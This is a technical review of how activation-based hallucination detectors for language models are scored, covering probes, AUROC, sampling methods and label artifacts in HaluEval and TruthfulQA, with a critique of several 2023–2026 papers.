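# Benchmark and labeling pitfalls in evaluating activation-based hallucination detectors

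## How an activation-based detector is built and scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent but false text, which researchers call a hallucination. The word has several meanings in the literature; here it means a factually wrong answer, unless a particular benchmark uses another criterion. A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Some detectors work from the model's output, using the probabilities it gave to its own words or comparing several of its answers to one question. An activation-based detector predicts whether an answer is false from internal numbers that the model computes while it reads or writes the answer.

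Activation-based detectors are appealing mostly because they need little extra computation. The model already computes the activations, so the detector only adds a small classifier, whereas methods that compare several answers have to generate each one. But the detector needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model.

Published scores for these detectors are often very high, but they vary widely. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports scores between 0.904 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) trained one kind of detector on Llama-3.3-70B, separately for each of several datasets. It scored 0.91 on HaluBench, which has questions from several domains, and 0.46 on RAGTruth, where the answers draw on retrieved documents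 and human experts labeled whether they were faithful to those documents. The model and training method were the same, so the difference came from the datasets.

### From a question to a score

Suppose a model receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "Sydney" as one text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers in what is called a forward pass. At every layer $\ell$ and every token $t$, the model computes a vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$, called the hidden state or activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a text of ten tokens yields 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers.

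That is far too much for a small classifier, so the designer picks a token and a layer. Most designers pick the last token of the answer. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole answer. The main alternative is to average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. Designers usually choose a layer around the middle of the stack or somewhat above it. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the best single layer was 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B, with the neighboring layers nearly as good.

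The hidden state $h$ then goes into a probe, a small classifier that somebody has trained to predict a label from it. The standard probe is logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output $p$ is the detector's score. Geometrically, the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along one fixed direction, $w$, and does nothing else. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that bring $p$ close to 1 on hallucinated examples ($y_i = 1$) and close to 0 on correct ones ($y_i = 0$), by minimizing

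$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalizes large weights. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 parameters, while Aiersilan had 400 items per dataset and trained on 280 of them. With that many weights and so few examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. A high score on the training items is therefore no evidence that the probe works, so researchers report the score on held-out items. The penalty improves that score too. Lee and colleagues measured an average of 0.952 with it and 0.928 without it across three models and three datasets.

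The labels $y_i$ may come from word overlap with a reference answer (the answer that the dataset lists as correct), an entailment model that checks whether two texts imply each other, a judge model (a language model prompted to mark answers) or a person. Training fits the probe to whatever the labels track. If the label source tends to mark long answers wrong, a probe that detects answer length will score well.

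### AUROC by hand

The usual summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is no help. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Six invented answers are enough to compute one:

| Answer | Label | Score $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | hallucinated | 0.9 |
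| The chemical symbol for gold is Ag | hallucinated | 0.6 |
| Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch* | hallucinated | 0.4 |
| The largest planet is Jupiter | correct | 0.7 |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | correct | 0.3 |
| Jane Austen wrote *Emma* | correct | 0.2 |

Three hallucinations and three correct answers make nine pairs. The Sydney answer, at 0.9, outscores all three correct answers. The gold answer, at 0.6, outscores two and loses to Jupiter. The *Middlemarch* answer, at 0.4, also outscores two. That is seven pairs out of nine, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. In general, with $n_h$ hallucinated and $n_c$ correct answers and scores $s$,

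$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_h\, n_c}\sum_{i \in \text{hall.}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{corr.}} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big),$$

with a tie counting as half a win.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With the scores in the table, a rule that flags everything above 0.5 gets four of the six answers right. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.78, but the same rule then flags nothing. AUROC and accuracy can therefore give quite different impressions of the same detector, and a good AUROC doesn't show where to put the threshold.

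### Two ways to test

In a supplied-answer test, the dataset provides labeled true and false answers, usually in roughly equal numbers, and the model only processes them. In a generated-answer test, the model produces its own answer, as it would for a user. A person or an automated grader must then label that answer correct or hallucinated, and may label it incorrectly.

### SAPLMA, the worked case

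*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports both kinds of test for SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations"), the detector that later work most often starts from. Its results are dated because both language models in the study are small and old, but the design is worth knowing in detail.

The training data were 6,084 short sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, Azaria and Mitchell used tables of facts. They made true sentences by pairing an item with its own property ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by using the property from another row (34 instead of 1). For scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and then the opposite of each, and dropped 48 that a human annotator questioned.

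"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" fed true and false sentences to OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, both 32-layer models, and recorded the hidden state at the final word from layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Each layer got its own classifier, a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that it could not rely on facts specific to one topic, such as cities. The best average accuracy was 0.71 for OPT (layer 20) and 0.83 for LLAMA2 (layer 16), where guessing gives 0.5. With LLAMA2, accuracy ranged from 0.69 on chemical elements to 0.92 on cities. The same network on top of BERT, an older text-encoding model, reached only 0.54, which is some evidence that the wording of the sentences alone did not reveal the labels.

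In a harder test, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT a true statement, let it write the next one, and kept 245 factual sentences, which three people checked on the web. The classifier had been trained only on the 6,084 supplied sentences. At its best layer, this time the 28th, it reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 0.64, because it called about 70% of the sentences true when about half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, roughly 0.88 instead of 0.5, which raised accuracy on the rest to 0.71. This is a real example of the halved-scores problem from the table above, since the classifier ranked the sentences tolerably but its original threshold was in the wrong place. GPT-4, prompted to mark the sentences true or false, got 84.4% right.

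Many later comparisons use the name "SAPLMA" for a different classifier from the original. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, for example, used it for logistic regression with the layer chosen by cross-validation. The substitution probably makes little difference. Aiersilan trained both linear probes and small neural networks on twelve combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROC never differed by more than 0.010.

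### Activation methods that do without labels

A trained probe needs hundreds or thousands of labeled answers. Two well-known methods try to avoid that. For EigenScore, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, have the model answer one question $K = 10$ times and take the last token's hidden state in the middle layer for each answer. They then compute

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i ,$$

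where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K \times K$ covariance matrix of those hidden states, plus a small constant. When the ten answers mean the same thing, the hidden states nearly coincide, most eigenvalues are close to zero and $E$ is low. A high $E$ means scattered answers, which counts as a sign of hallucination. There is no training at all. But a model that repeats one mistake ten times gets a low $E$, and since the score belongs to the question, it cannot tell a dataset's true answer from its false one.

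*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) trains a classifier on guessed labels. It collects unlabeled answers from the model and finds the few directions in which their hidden states vary most. It provisionally labels answers that lie far out along those directions "hallucinated" and the others "truthful", on the assumption that false answers are the outliers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, this reached an AUROC of 0.786 with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on real labels. The method presumably still needs some labels, because Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off using a separate set of 100 question-answer pairs.

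Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore works clearly better in the middle layers than in the last, and better with the last token than with an average over tokens. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that re-implements many detectors, uses the last layer and the token average by default. Weak EigenScore results in other papers may partly reflect such settings.

### What a high AUROC supports

People read three different claims into a high AUROC, and the evidence for each is different.

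The modest claim is that the probe separates these test items, and AUROC on held-out items measures how well it does so. If the split is clean and the test set is large enough, AUROC is sufficient to evaluate that claim.

A much bigger claim is that the model internally represents that it is wrong. Azaria and Mitchell put it in their title. The difficulty is that a hidden state carries a great deal of information about the text, including its topic, length and style, and any of these will do for a probe if it happens to differ between the true and the false answers. Lee and colleagues take up this worry for what they call the mean shift, the direction from the average hidden state of correct answers to that of hallucinated ones. They offer five replies:

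- answer length alone reaches an AUROC of at most 0.61;
- probes trained on random labels fall to chance;
- the pattern repeats in Llama, Mistral and Qwen;
- removing the direction from the hidden states brings detection down to chance;
- pushing Qwen's hidden states along the direction makes its choices on TruthfulQA less truthful, and projecting the direction out makes them more so.

The first four results are weaker evidence, because they could also arise if the false answers in a dataset were just phrased differently from the true ones. Length would still predict little, random labels would still give chance accuracy, three models reading the same sentences would still show the same pattern, and removing the direction that encodes the phrasing would still make the probe fail. The intervention is better evidence because it changes what the model does, but it covers only one model and one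 dataset. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that only tests on freely generated text could rule out such confounds.

Anyone who runs a chatbot needs a detector that works in use, and a good AUROC doesn't establish that. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. On a test set that is half hallucinations, 80% of its flags are right. If only 50 of 1,000 answers are false, it catches 40 of them but also flags 190 of the 950 correct answers, so only 40 of its 230 flags, about 17%, are right, even though its AUROC is the same. The AUROC may well change too, because in real use the model writes the answers itself. When Lee and colleagues applied the mean-shift direction from supplied answers to Qwen's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing.

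Either of the last two claims can also be true without the other. If false answers run longer in some application, a detector that only measures length is useful there but provides no evidence about what the model represents. A model could also carry a real signal that a probe misses because the probe was trained on the wrong data.

A measured score can mislead at any of these points:

1. The dataset wrote the answers, and the probe picks up how its true and false answers differ as text.
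2. TruthfulQA's answers carry hints about their own labels.
3. Word overlap with a reference answer marks correct answers wrong, often because of their length.
4. Entailment models and judge models make labeling mistakes of their own.
5. A fixed answer format changes what there is to detect.
6. The question alone predicts the label, and the probe fails on the next dataset.
7. The comparison leaves out simple rivals, or runs them badly.
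8. Training items leak into the test, the test score picks the layer, or the test set is too small.

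## Answers written by the dataset instead of the model

HaluEval, a benchmark that many detector papers use, includes a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The dataset supplies a correct answer, "Conservative", and a false one, "Labour Party". To run a supplied-answer test, a researcher makes two texts, each with the question and one of the answers, and passes each text through the model once. The researcher then labels the hidden state at the end of each text, using "correct" for the text with "Conservative" and "hallucinated" for the text with "Labour Party".

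This test appeals to researchers because the labels come with the dataset, so nobody has to grade answers, and exactly half the items are hallucinations. Each question also appears once with each label, so the question alone can't predict the label. A probe can't score well by learning, for example, that questions about obscure politicians are hard.

### Why a question-only score always gets 0.5

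EigenScore and similar sampling methods score the question, not any particular answer. In a test with supplied answers, they therefore give both answers to a question, such as "Conservative" and "Labour Party", the same score.

Call the score of question $i$ $s_i$, and let there be $n$ questions. The hallucinated answers have the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the correct answers have exactly the same list. The AUROC is then

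$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big),$$

where $i$ runs over the hallucinated answers and $j$ over the correct ones. The $n$ terms with $i = j$ are ties and contribute $\tfrac12$ each. For two different questions $i$ and $j$, take the term $(i,j)$ together with the term $(j,i)$. If the scores differ, one term is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are $\tfrac12$. Either way the two terms add up to 1, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ such couples. The total is

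$$\frac{n}{2} + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{n^2}{2},$$

so the AUROC is exactly $\tfrac12$.

The AUROC is 0.5 however good the score is, even if it perfectly predicts which questions the model will get wrong. This result requires complete pairs and one score per question. If a researcher draws fresh samples for each member of a pair, the two scores differ by chance and the AUROC varies around 0.5. Unpaired items in the test set can also shift it slightly.

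The proof does not apply to a detector whose score depends on the supplied answer, such as the probability that the model assigns to the words "Labour Party". A sampling method could also compare the supplied answer with the sampled ones, since ten samples of "Conservative" are some evidence against "Labour Party". But that is a different detector from one that only measures how much the samples differ from each other.

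### A comparison that one side could not win

Aiersilan compared probes with sampling methods on this kind of test, using 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four datasets were TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FEVER and a set that Aiersilan built from simple facts, such as "The capital of France is" followed by "Paris" or "Berlin". FEVER consists of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The sampling methods were EigenScore and self-consistency, which measures how well five sampled answers agree. Aiersilan also tested attention entropy, which measures how widely the last token of the answer spreads its attention over the earlier text. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three models.

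| Dataset | Linear probe | EigenScore | Self-consistency | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.478–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.465–0.522 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.425–0.502 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Simple facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.500–0.502 | 0.639–0.774 |

Aiersilan attributes the gap between the probe and the sampling methods to a mismatch between the test and the sampling methods, and doesn't conclude from these numbers that sampling is useless. The probe takes the labeled answer as input, whereas the sampling methods generate new text from the prompt and don't use that answer. Aiersilan expects them to recover much of their published performance when the model writes the answers.

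This explanation is right and, if anything, too cautious. Aiersilan describes the diversity of the samples as "only weakly correlated" with whether the supplied answer is true, but for complete pairs there is no correlation. The small departures from 0.5 in the table are what one would expect from 400 items, random sampling and some incomplete pairs (correct answers made up between 50.0% and 51.3% of a dataset). FEVER's claims don't come in question pairs, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them, but by Aiersilan's description the samples there also don't depend on the text that carries the label.

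The paper's conclusion nevertheless calls probing "more effective" than sampling "in this regime". The comparison can't support even that limited claim, because sampling could not have outperformed probing in it. It does support the claim that probing takes less compute.

The probe's perfect score on the simple-facts set is not surprising, because the same fact very likely occurs in both training and test data. The set has 400 items but draws on only 78 facts (30 capitals, 20 chemical symbols, 20 authors and 8 planets). Two items per fact would make 156 items, so facts must recur, and Aiersilan split the items by label, not by fact.

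The HaluEval row is also odd. Attention entropy, a single number that requires no training, reaches 0.941 with Llama in the first block of the network, before the model has done much processing. Aiersilan put a reference passage before each question in this dataset, and suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. That may be right, but the first-block attention pattern could also reflect the answer's length or its repetition of words from the passage. Either would separate the labels if HaluEval's true and false answers differ in that respect.

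### How HaluEval got its false answers

There are good reasons to think they do. As Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe in *HaluEval*, the question-answering part of the benchmark started from HotpotQA, an existing dataset with a question, background text and a correct answer for each item. They gave all three to ChatGPT and told it to write an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong. The instructions offered four ways to go wrong:

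- contradict the background text or make something up
- misunderstand the question
- answer too generally or too specifically
- draw a conclusion that the text does not support

ChatGPT wrote two false answers per question, one from a single long instruction and one from an instruction given in stages, then picked the better one. Li and colleagues used this filter to keep the false answers that were hardest to spot, and produced 10,000 question-answering examples.

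This procedure leaves at least three cues. The most basic is authorship, because the correct answers come from HotpotQA and all the false ones from ChatGPT. A classifier that recognizes ChatGPT's phrasing can tell them apart without using the facts the questions ask about. The filter can't remove this cue, since ChatGPT wrote both candidate false answers.

The false answers may also be longer than the correct ones. The instructions allowed the false answer "about 5 more words" than the correct one. If the correct answer is a single word, such as "Conservative", five more words make the false answer six times as long. ChatGPT didn't always use this allowance, as "Labour Party" shows, and the instructions don't establish the actual difference in length, but even a modest average difference would be enough to help a probe.

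The last cue is whether the answer's words appear in the passage. Correct answers tend to repeat a phrase from it, while ChatGPT wrote the false answers under instructions that explicitly invited it to make up information the passage doesn't contain. An answer that shares no words with the passage is therefore probably false.

Li and colleagues built HaluEval to test whether language models could recognize hallucinations when asked, not to test trained probes. They showed each model one answer at a time, chosen at random from the pair. On the question-answering part, ChatGPT got 62.59% right and GPT-3 got 49.21%, slightly worse than guessing. Aiersilan's linear probes got between 96.7% and 97.9% right. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because Aiersilan's prompts included the reference passage, and Li and colleagues found that such knowledge helps models recognize hallucinations. The probes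 also learned from labeled examples, which the prompted models didn't have. But a classifier can use labeled examples to pick up quirks of phrasing, so a gap this large is at least a reason to check for them.

HaluEval also has a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to user requests, and human labelers found hallucinations in 19.5% of them. ChatGPT made these errors without being told to, so they better represent the errors a detector has to catch in use. Aiersilan's 0.998, however, comes from the question-answering pairs.

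### PARALLAX: an important result on shaky numbers

*PARALLAX*, by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, is the broadest attempt to find out how much of the published progress depends on such cues. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets, but it tests all the methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. It tests a handful of detectors on the other eleven models, using two datasets.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, DRIFT, averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way up the network. It computes how the average changes between each pair of layers and feeds the changes to a logistic regression. DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but 0.62 on answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself. They conclude that most of the original score came from the way the benchmark was built.

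That conclusion is plausible, and it would matter a great deal to the field. Unfortunately, the paper is weak support for it.

The trouble starts with the control that is meant to expose text cues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call it TxtEmb and define it as

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer, and tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. They report that this control scores 0.98 on HaluEval. It can't. The formula compares the two answers to a question with each other, so it yields one number per question, and the proof above puts its AUROC at exactly 0.5.

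The code may instead compare each answer with the reference, which would explain the 0.98. The correct answer is the reference, or close to it, so its similarity is about 1, and almost any false answer scores lower. But a control that uses the correct answer in this way would do just as well with "Paris" and "Berlin", where the false answer has no telltale phrasing. A high score would therefore not show whether the answers differ in style, which is what the control was meant to test.

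Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a detector as exploiting an artifact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. Even with a sound control, this inference wouldn't be justified, because two methods can get the same score for different reasons. For example, a historian who judged answers on their facts and ignored word counts would also do very well on HaluEval.

The figures also disagree with one another.

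| Item in *PARALLAX* | Value in one place | Value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.910, 0.640 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.55 | 0.890, 0.401 |
| All methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| TxtEmb on HaluBench | about 0.50 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA's answers | supplied | generated |

The HaluEval line directly affects the main result. The fall to 0.62 is 0.34 when measured from 0.96, but only 0.02 when measured from 0.640, the figure for training and testing on HaluEval in the paper's own transfer experiment. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also don't explain how they labeled the answers that Llama wrote, and a bad label source can push a detector's score toward 0.5 even if the benchmark is sound.

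The 0.78 on RAGTruth contradicts one of the paper's main findings, that no method works on that dataset. It comes from a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. The number may be a mistake or the best result in the column, but the paper includes it in the table without discussing it in the text.

A comparison with Aiersilan raises another doubt about *PARALLAX*. In *PARALLAX*, a linear probe on the last token gets only 0.54 on HaluEval, while Aiersilan got 0.998 with nearly the same probe. The models differ in size, but that hardly explains a gap between near-chance and near-perfect scores. The prompts may be part of the reason. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that their prompts for HaluEval and three other datasets contain both the correct and the false answer. Aiersilan, like Li and colleagues, showed the models one answer at a time. If the *PARALLAX* prompts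 do contain both answers, the results on those four datasets tell us little about how detectors perform in the usual one-answer test.

The paper also treats a score of 0.50 on these datasets as a sign that a method can't detect hallucinations. That conclusion doesn't follow for EigenScore, which gets exactly 0.50 on both HaluEval and MedHallu, because it can't get any other score on complete pairs.

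### Whether HaluBench's answers are generated

The most encouraging result in *PARALLAX* is that DRIFT and the last-token probe both reach an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify this dataset as "live-generated", meaning the model under test responds freely. If that classification is correct, the probes detect a model's own hallucinations quite well.

HaluBench doesn't fit that description. According to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), each of its roughly 15,000 entries contains a passage, a question, an answer and a PASS or FAIL label, so the answers come with the dataset. That paper too calls the answers LLM responses, but it dropped those with fewer than three tokens, which left 9,616 entries. More than a third of the answers are therefore one or two tokens long, which is typical of reading-comprehension datasets but short for a chatbot.

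Patronus AI released HaluBench, and the results table in its documentation, *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)*, has columns for HaluEval, RAGTruth and FinanceBench. HaluBench therefore seems to include items from HaluEval, which *PARALLAX* sets aside as contaminated. Patronus AI also trained its own detector on answers from existing question-answering datasets, after altering some of the answers to make them false, and HaluBench appears to contain similar examples. The 0.91 is best read as another result on supplied answers. A text control at 0.77 would make sense on such a dataset, but not if the model had written the answers freely, because there would be no pair of texts to compare.

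RAGTruth has a similar problem. Language models generated its answers, but human experts labeled them before Meta released Llama-3.3-70B in December 2024. Unless Hussain and Kantarcioglu commissioned new labels, which they don't mention, Llama was processing other models' answers there too. The HaluEval re-run, whose labels are unexplained, is then the only result in *PARALLAX* that clearly concerns a model's own answers.

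### Edited errors and a model's own errors

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence for a drop, though it is older and studies a slightly different task. Llama-2-13b summarized news articles, continued conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators then marked the hallucinations in each response, defined as statements that the given text did not support, even if they were true.

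CH-Wang and colleagues assembled a second collection with deliberately created errors. For the news summaries, they used an existing set of human-written summaries that people had edited to introduce mistakes. For the other two tasks, they left the human-written response alone and changed the source. For example, they removed the word "pub" from the attributes, which made a true description of a pub unsupported. With this design, a detector can't infer the label from the wording of the response alone, although it might still infer it from an odd-looking source.

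The probes are scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination with the share of hallucinations that the probe flags. The last column shows the F1 score from flagging responses at random, at the rate that gives the highest score.

| Task | Train and test on created errors | Train on created, test on the model's own | Train and test on the model's own | Random flags, the model's own |
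|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The restaurant probe looks almost perfect on created errors and is no better than random flags on Llama's own. The conversation probe keeps only a small advantage. F1 depends on how common hallucinations are, so the first column isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the second, third and fourth columns use the same test responses. They show that the information was there to find. A probe trained on the model's own errors reached 0.90 on restaurants, and CH-Wang and colleagues had matched the amount of training data for that task and for conversations. (The news probe had fewer created examples to learn from.)

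ChatGPT's phrasing cannot fully explain the poor transfer. In two of the three tasks, the constructed errors had no special wording in the response, and the probes still transferred badly. Errors that people construct seem to differ from errors that models make.

### A text-only control that doesn't need the answer key

A better control than TxtEmb is easy to build. Take the probe's equation and replace the hidden state with a description of the answer's words:

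$$p_{\text{text}}(a) = \sigma\big(w \cdot x(a) + b\big).$$

Here $x(a)$ contains the TF-IDF weights for answer $a$, and it should also include the answer's length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. The control trains on the same labels as the probe and scores each held-out answer without using the question, the other answer or the reference. Both answers to a question must be on the same side of the train/test split. For datasets with a passage, a second version can add the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage.

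If this control gets 0.95 on HaluEval, a probe's 0.998 is very weak evidence that the probe detects truth. The probe's score is stronger evidence if the control gets only 0.5, because word choice and length are then unlikely to explain it. Azaria and Mitchell's comparison with BERT was a similar control.

A high control score still doesn't prove that the probe uses the same cues. To test this, researchers can check whether the probe is right on the held-out pairs that the control gets wrong. This requires a lot of data. Aiersilan's test sets had 80 items, or at most 40 pairs, so a control that is right 95% of the time would leave two pairs to check. HaluEval has 10,000 pairs, so the experiment is feasible there.

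The control should also have little factual knowledge. A large language model fine-tuned on the answers might do well by using facts it already encodes, such as who opened the Royal Spa Centre, so its success wouldn't show that the dataset has a flaw. A classifier that uses only word counts avoids this problem, as long as the same facts don't appear in both the training and test data.

### Recognizing a falsehood and catching one's own

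If a probe passes this check, a defender of supplied-answer tests can fairly say that it has found a useful difference in how the model processes true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLAMA2 worked on topics absent from its training data, and it is hard to see how style alone would produce that.

A probe that detects false answers in supplied text won't necessarily detect the model's own errors. For example, a model might have stored the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and its hidden states might mark answers as clearly right or wrong only for those 80. If the dataset supplies a true and a false answer to each question, a probe can pick out the false one for all 80 and for about half of the other 20, so its accuracy is about 90%. When the model writes its own answers, it gets the 80 right and the 20 wrong. None of these errors contradicts a stored answer, so the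 hidden states don't mark any of them as clearly wrong.

The effect depends on why the model made the errors. If it was guessing, the errors may get middling scores but would still rank above the correct answers, which look clearly right. The AUROC could then stay high even if the old threshold missed the errors. Something similar happened when Azaria and Mitchell applied their classifier to sentences written by OPT. If the model has learned a misconception, the error looks as right as any correct answer, and the ranking fails too.

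Supplied false answers are also often ones the model would hardly ever write, and a probe can learn to detect that improbability. The model's own answers are mostly ones it gave a high probability, so a cue that worked well on supplied text may be nearly absent from them. A signal found in supplied answers can disappear completely on the model's own answers, as Lee and colleagues' mean-shift direction did when it fell to chance on Qwen's.

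CH-Wang and colleagues report a result that complicates the distinction. They ran Llama-2-13b's responses through the 7b and 70b versions of the model, and probes trained on those hidden states worked about as well as probes trained on the 13b model's own. For these tasks, a probe trained on real errors doesn't seem to need access to the model that made them. The source text is in the prompt, so any competent model can compare the response with it. When a question has no source text, a model can check the answer only against what it learned in training.

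Whether the model wrote the answer matters most for claims about early warning. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) aim to predict a hallucination before the model finishes generating, and they use HaluEval as their main test before moving to a second dataset. HaluEval's supplied answers can't test that ability, because each answer was complete before the model read any of it. They are a reasonable test for a detector meant to check text the model didn't write, provided a text-only control has ruled out the easy cues.

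## What TruthfulQA measures and what its answers give away

HaluEval's false answers came from ChatGPT and its correct ones from an older dataset. TruthfulQA avoids this mismatch because the same three researchers compiled both its true and its false answers. It is a standard test for hallucination detectors, but most of its questions test whether a model repeats popular myths, which is only one way of being wrong, and the wording of an answer often reveals whether it is true. *CHORD* (October 2026), a paper presenting a new detector, still described TruthfulQA as "a direct benchmark for factual hallucination", which overstates what it measures.

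### How the questions and answers came about

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model produces because people often write them. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and finance. For the first batch, they sampled several answers to each question from GPT-3, the leading model at the time, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They drew on this experience to write the other 380 but didn't test them on GPT-3.

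Each question has a list of true answers and a list of false ones. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", the true answers come from a cited source and vary in detail (he was cremated, his remains are in Glendale, they are in the U.S.). Lin and colleagues found the false ones by searching the web for myths, such as that Disney is frozen or lies under Disneyland. Many answers in a list are near-paraphrases, because the lists were meant to help graders match whatever a model wrote.

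In TruthfulQA's main task, the model generates an answer, which counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" is therefore truthful, and this can inflate a detector's score. When the prompt told GPT-3 to decline unless it was certain, 58.1% of its answers were truthful, but only 21.4% were both truthful and informative. Practically all its false answers were informative. A detector that only recognized uninformative answers would therefore rank 63% of the truthful answers above the false ones and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of $0.63 + 0.37/2 \approx 0.82$. With the default prompt, GPT-3 rarely declined, and the same detector would get about 0.55.

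There is also a multiple-choice task. For each reference answer $a$ to a question $q$, the researcher computes the probability $P(a \mid q)$ that the model assigns to it. The score is the share of probability that goes to the true answers $T_q$ rather than the false ones $F_q$:

$$\frac{\sum_{a \in T_q} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T_q \cup F_q} P(a \mid q)}.$$

A variant called MC1 has one true answer and several false ones, and the model is right if it gives the true answer the highest probability. The 2021 models mostly scored below chance on the multiple-choice task, and larger models did worse than smaller ones.

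### From benchmark to training data

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for testing models that had not seen any of its questions. But training a probe requires labeled examples, and the benchmark's answer lists supply thousands of them.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used an approach that later studies followed. They collected 5,918 question-answer pairs, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. They passed each pair through LLaMA-7B as one text and recorded the output of every attention head (a component within a layer that moves information between tokens) at the last token. They then trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The best probe was 83.3% accurate.

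The stated baseline is 50%, but false answers outnumber true ones, so a probe that always predicted "false" would get about 56%. As described, the random split was also over question-answer pairs rather than questions. Nearly every test answer would then have had other answers to the same question in the training set, often paraphrases of it.

Li, Patel and colleagues report a 40-percentage-point gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy when writing answers, and take it as a sign that the model has information it doesn't use. But some of the gap may come from cues in the wording of the finished answers, which are given only to the probe.

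### Solving an item without the question

One TruthfulQA question is "What happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake?" The MC1 version has six options. In two of them you fall into the lake, in the next three you die, drown or fall in love with yourself, and in the last nothing happens.

Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, describe two tricks for picking the answer from such lists without seeing the question or knowing anything about the subject. One is to drop any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be right. This eliminates the two falls into the lake, which imply each other, and drowning, which implies dying. A guess among the three remaining options has a one-in-three chance of being right, up from one in six. The other trick is to pick the odd one out. In five of the options something happens to you, and the sixth,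 "nothing happens", is the correct answer.

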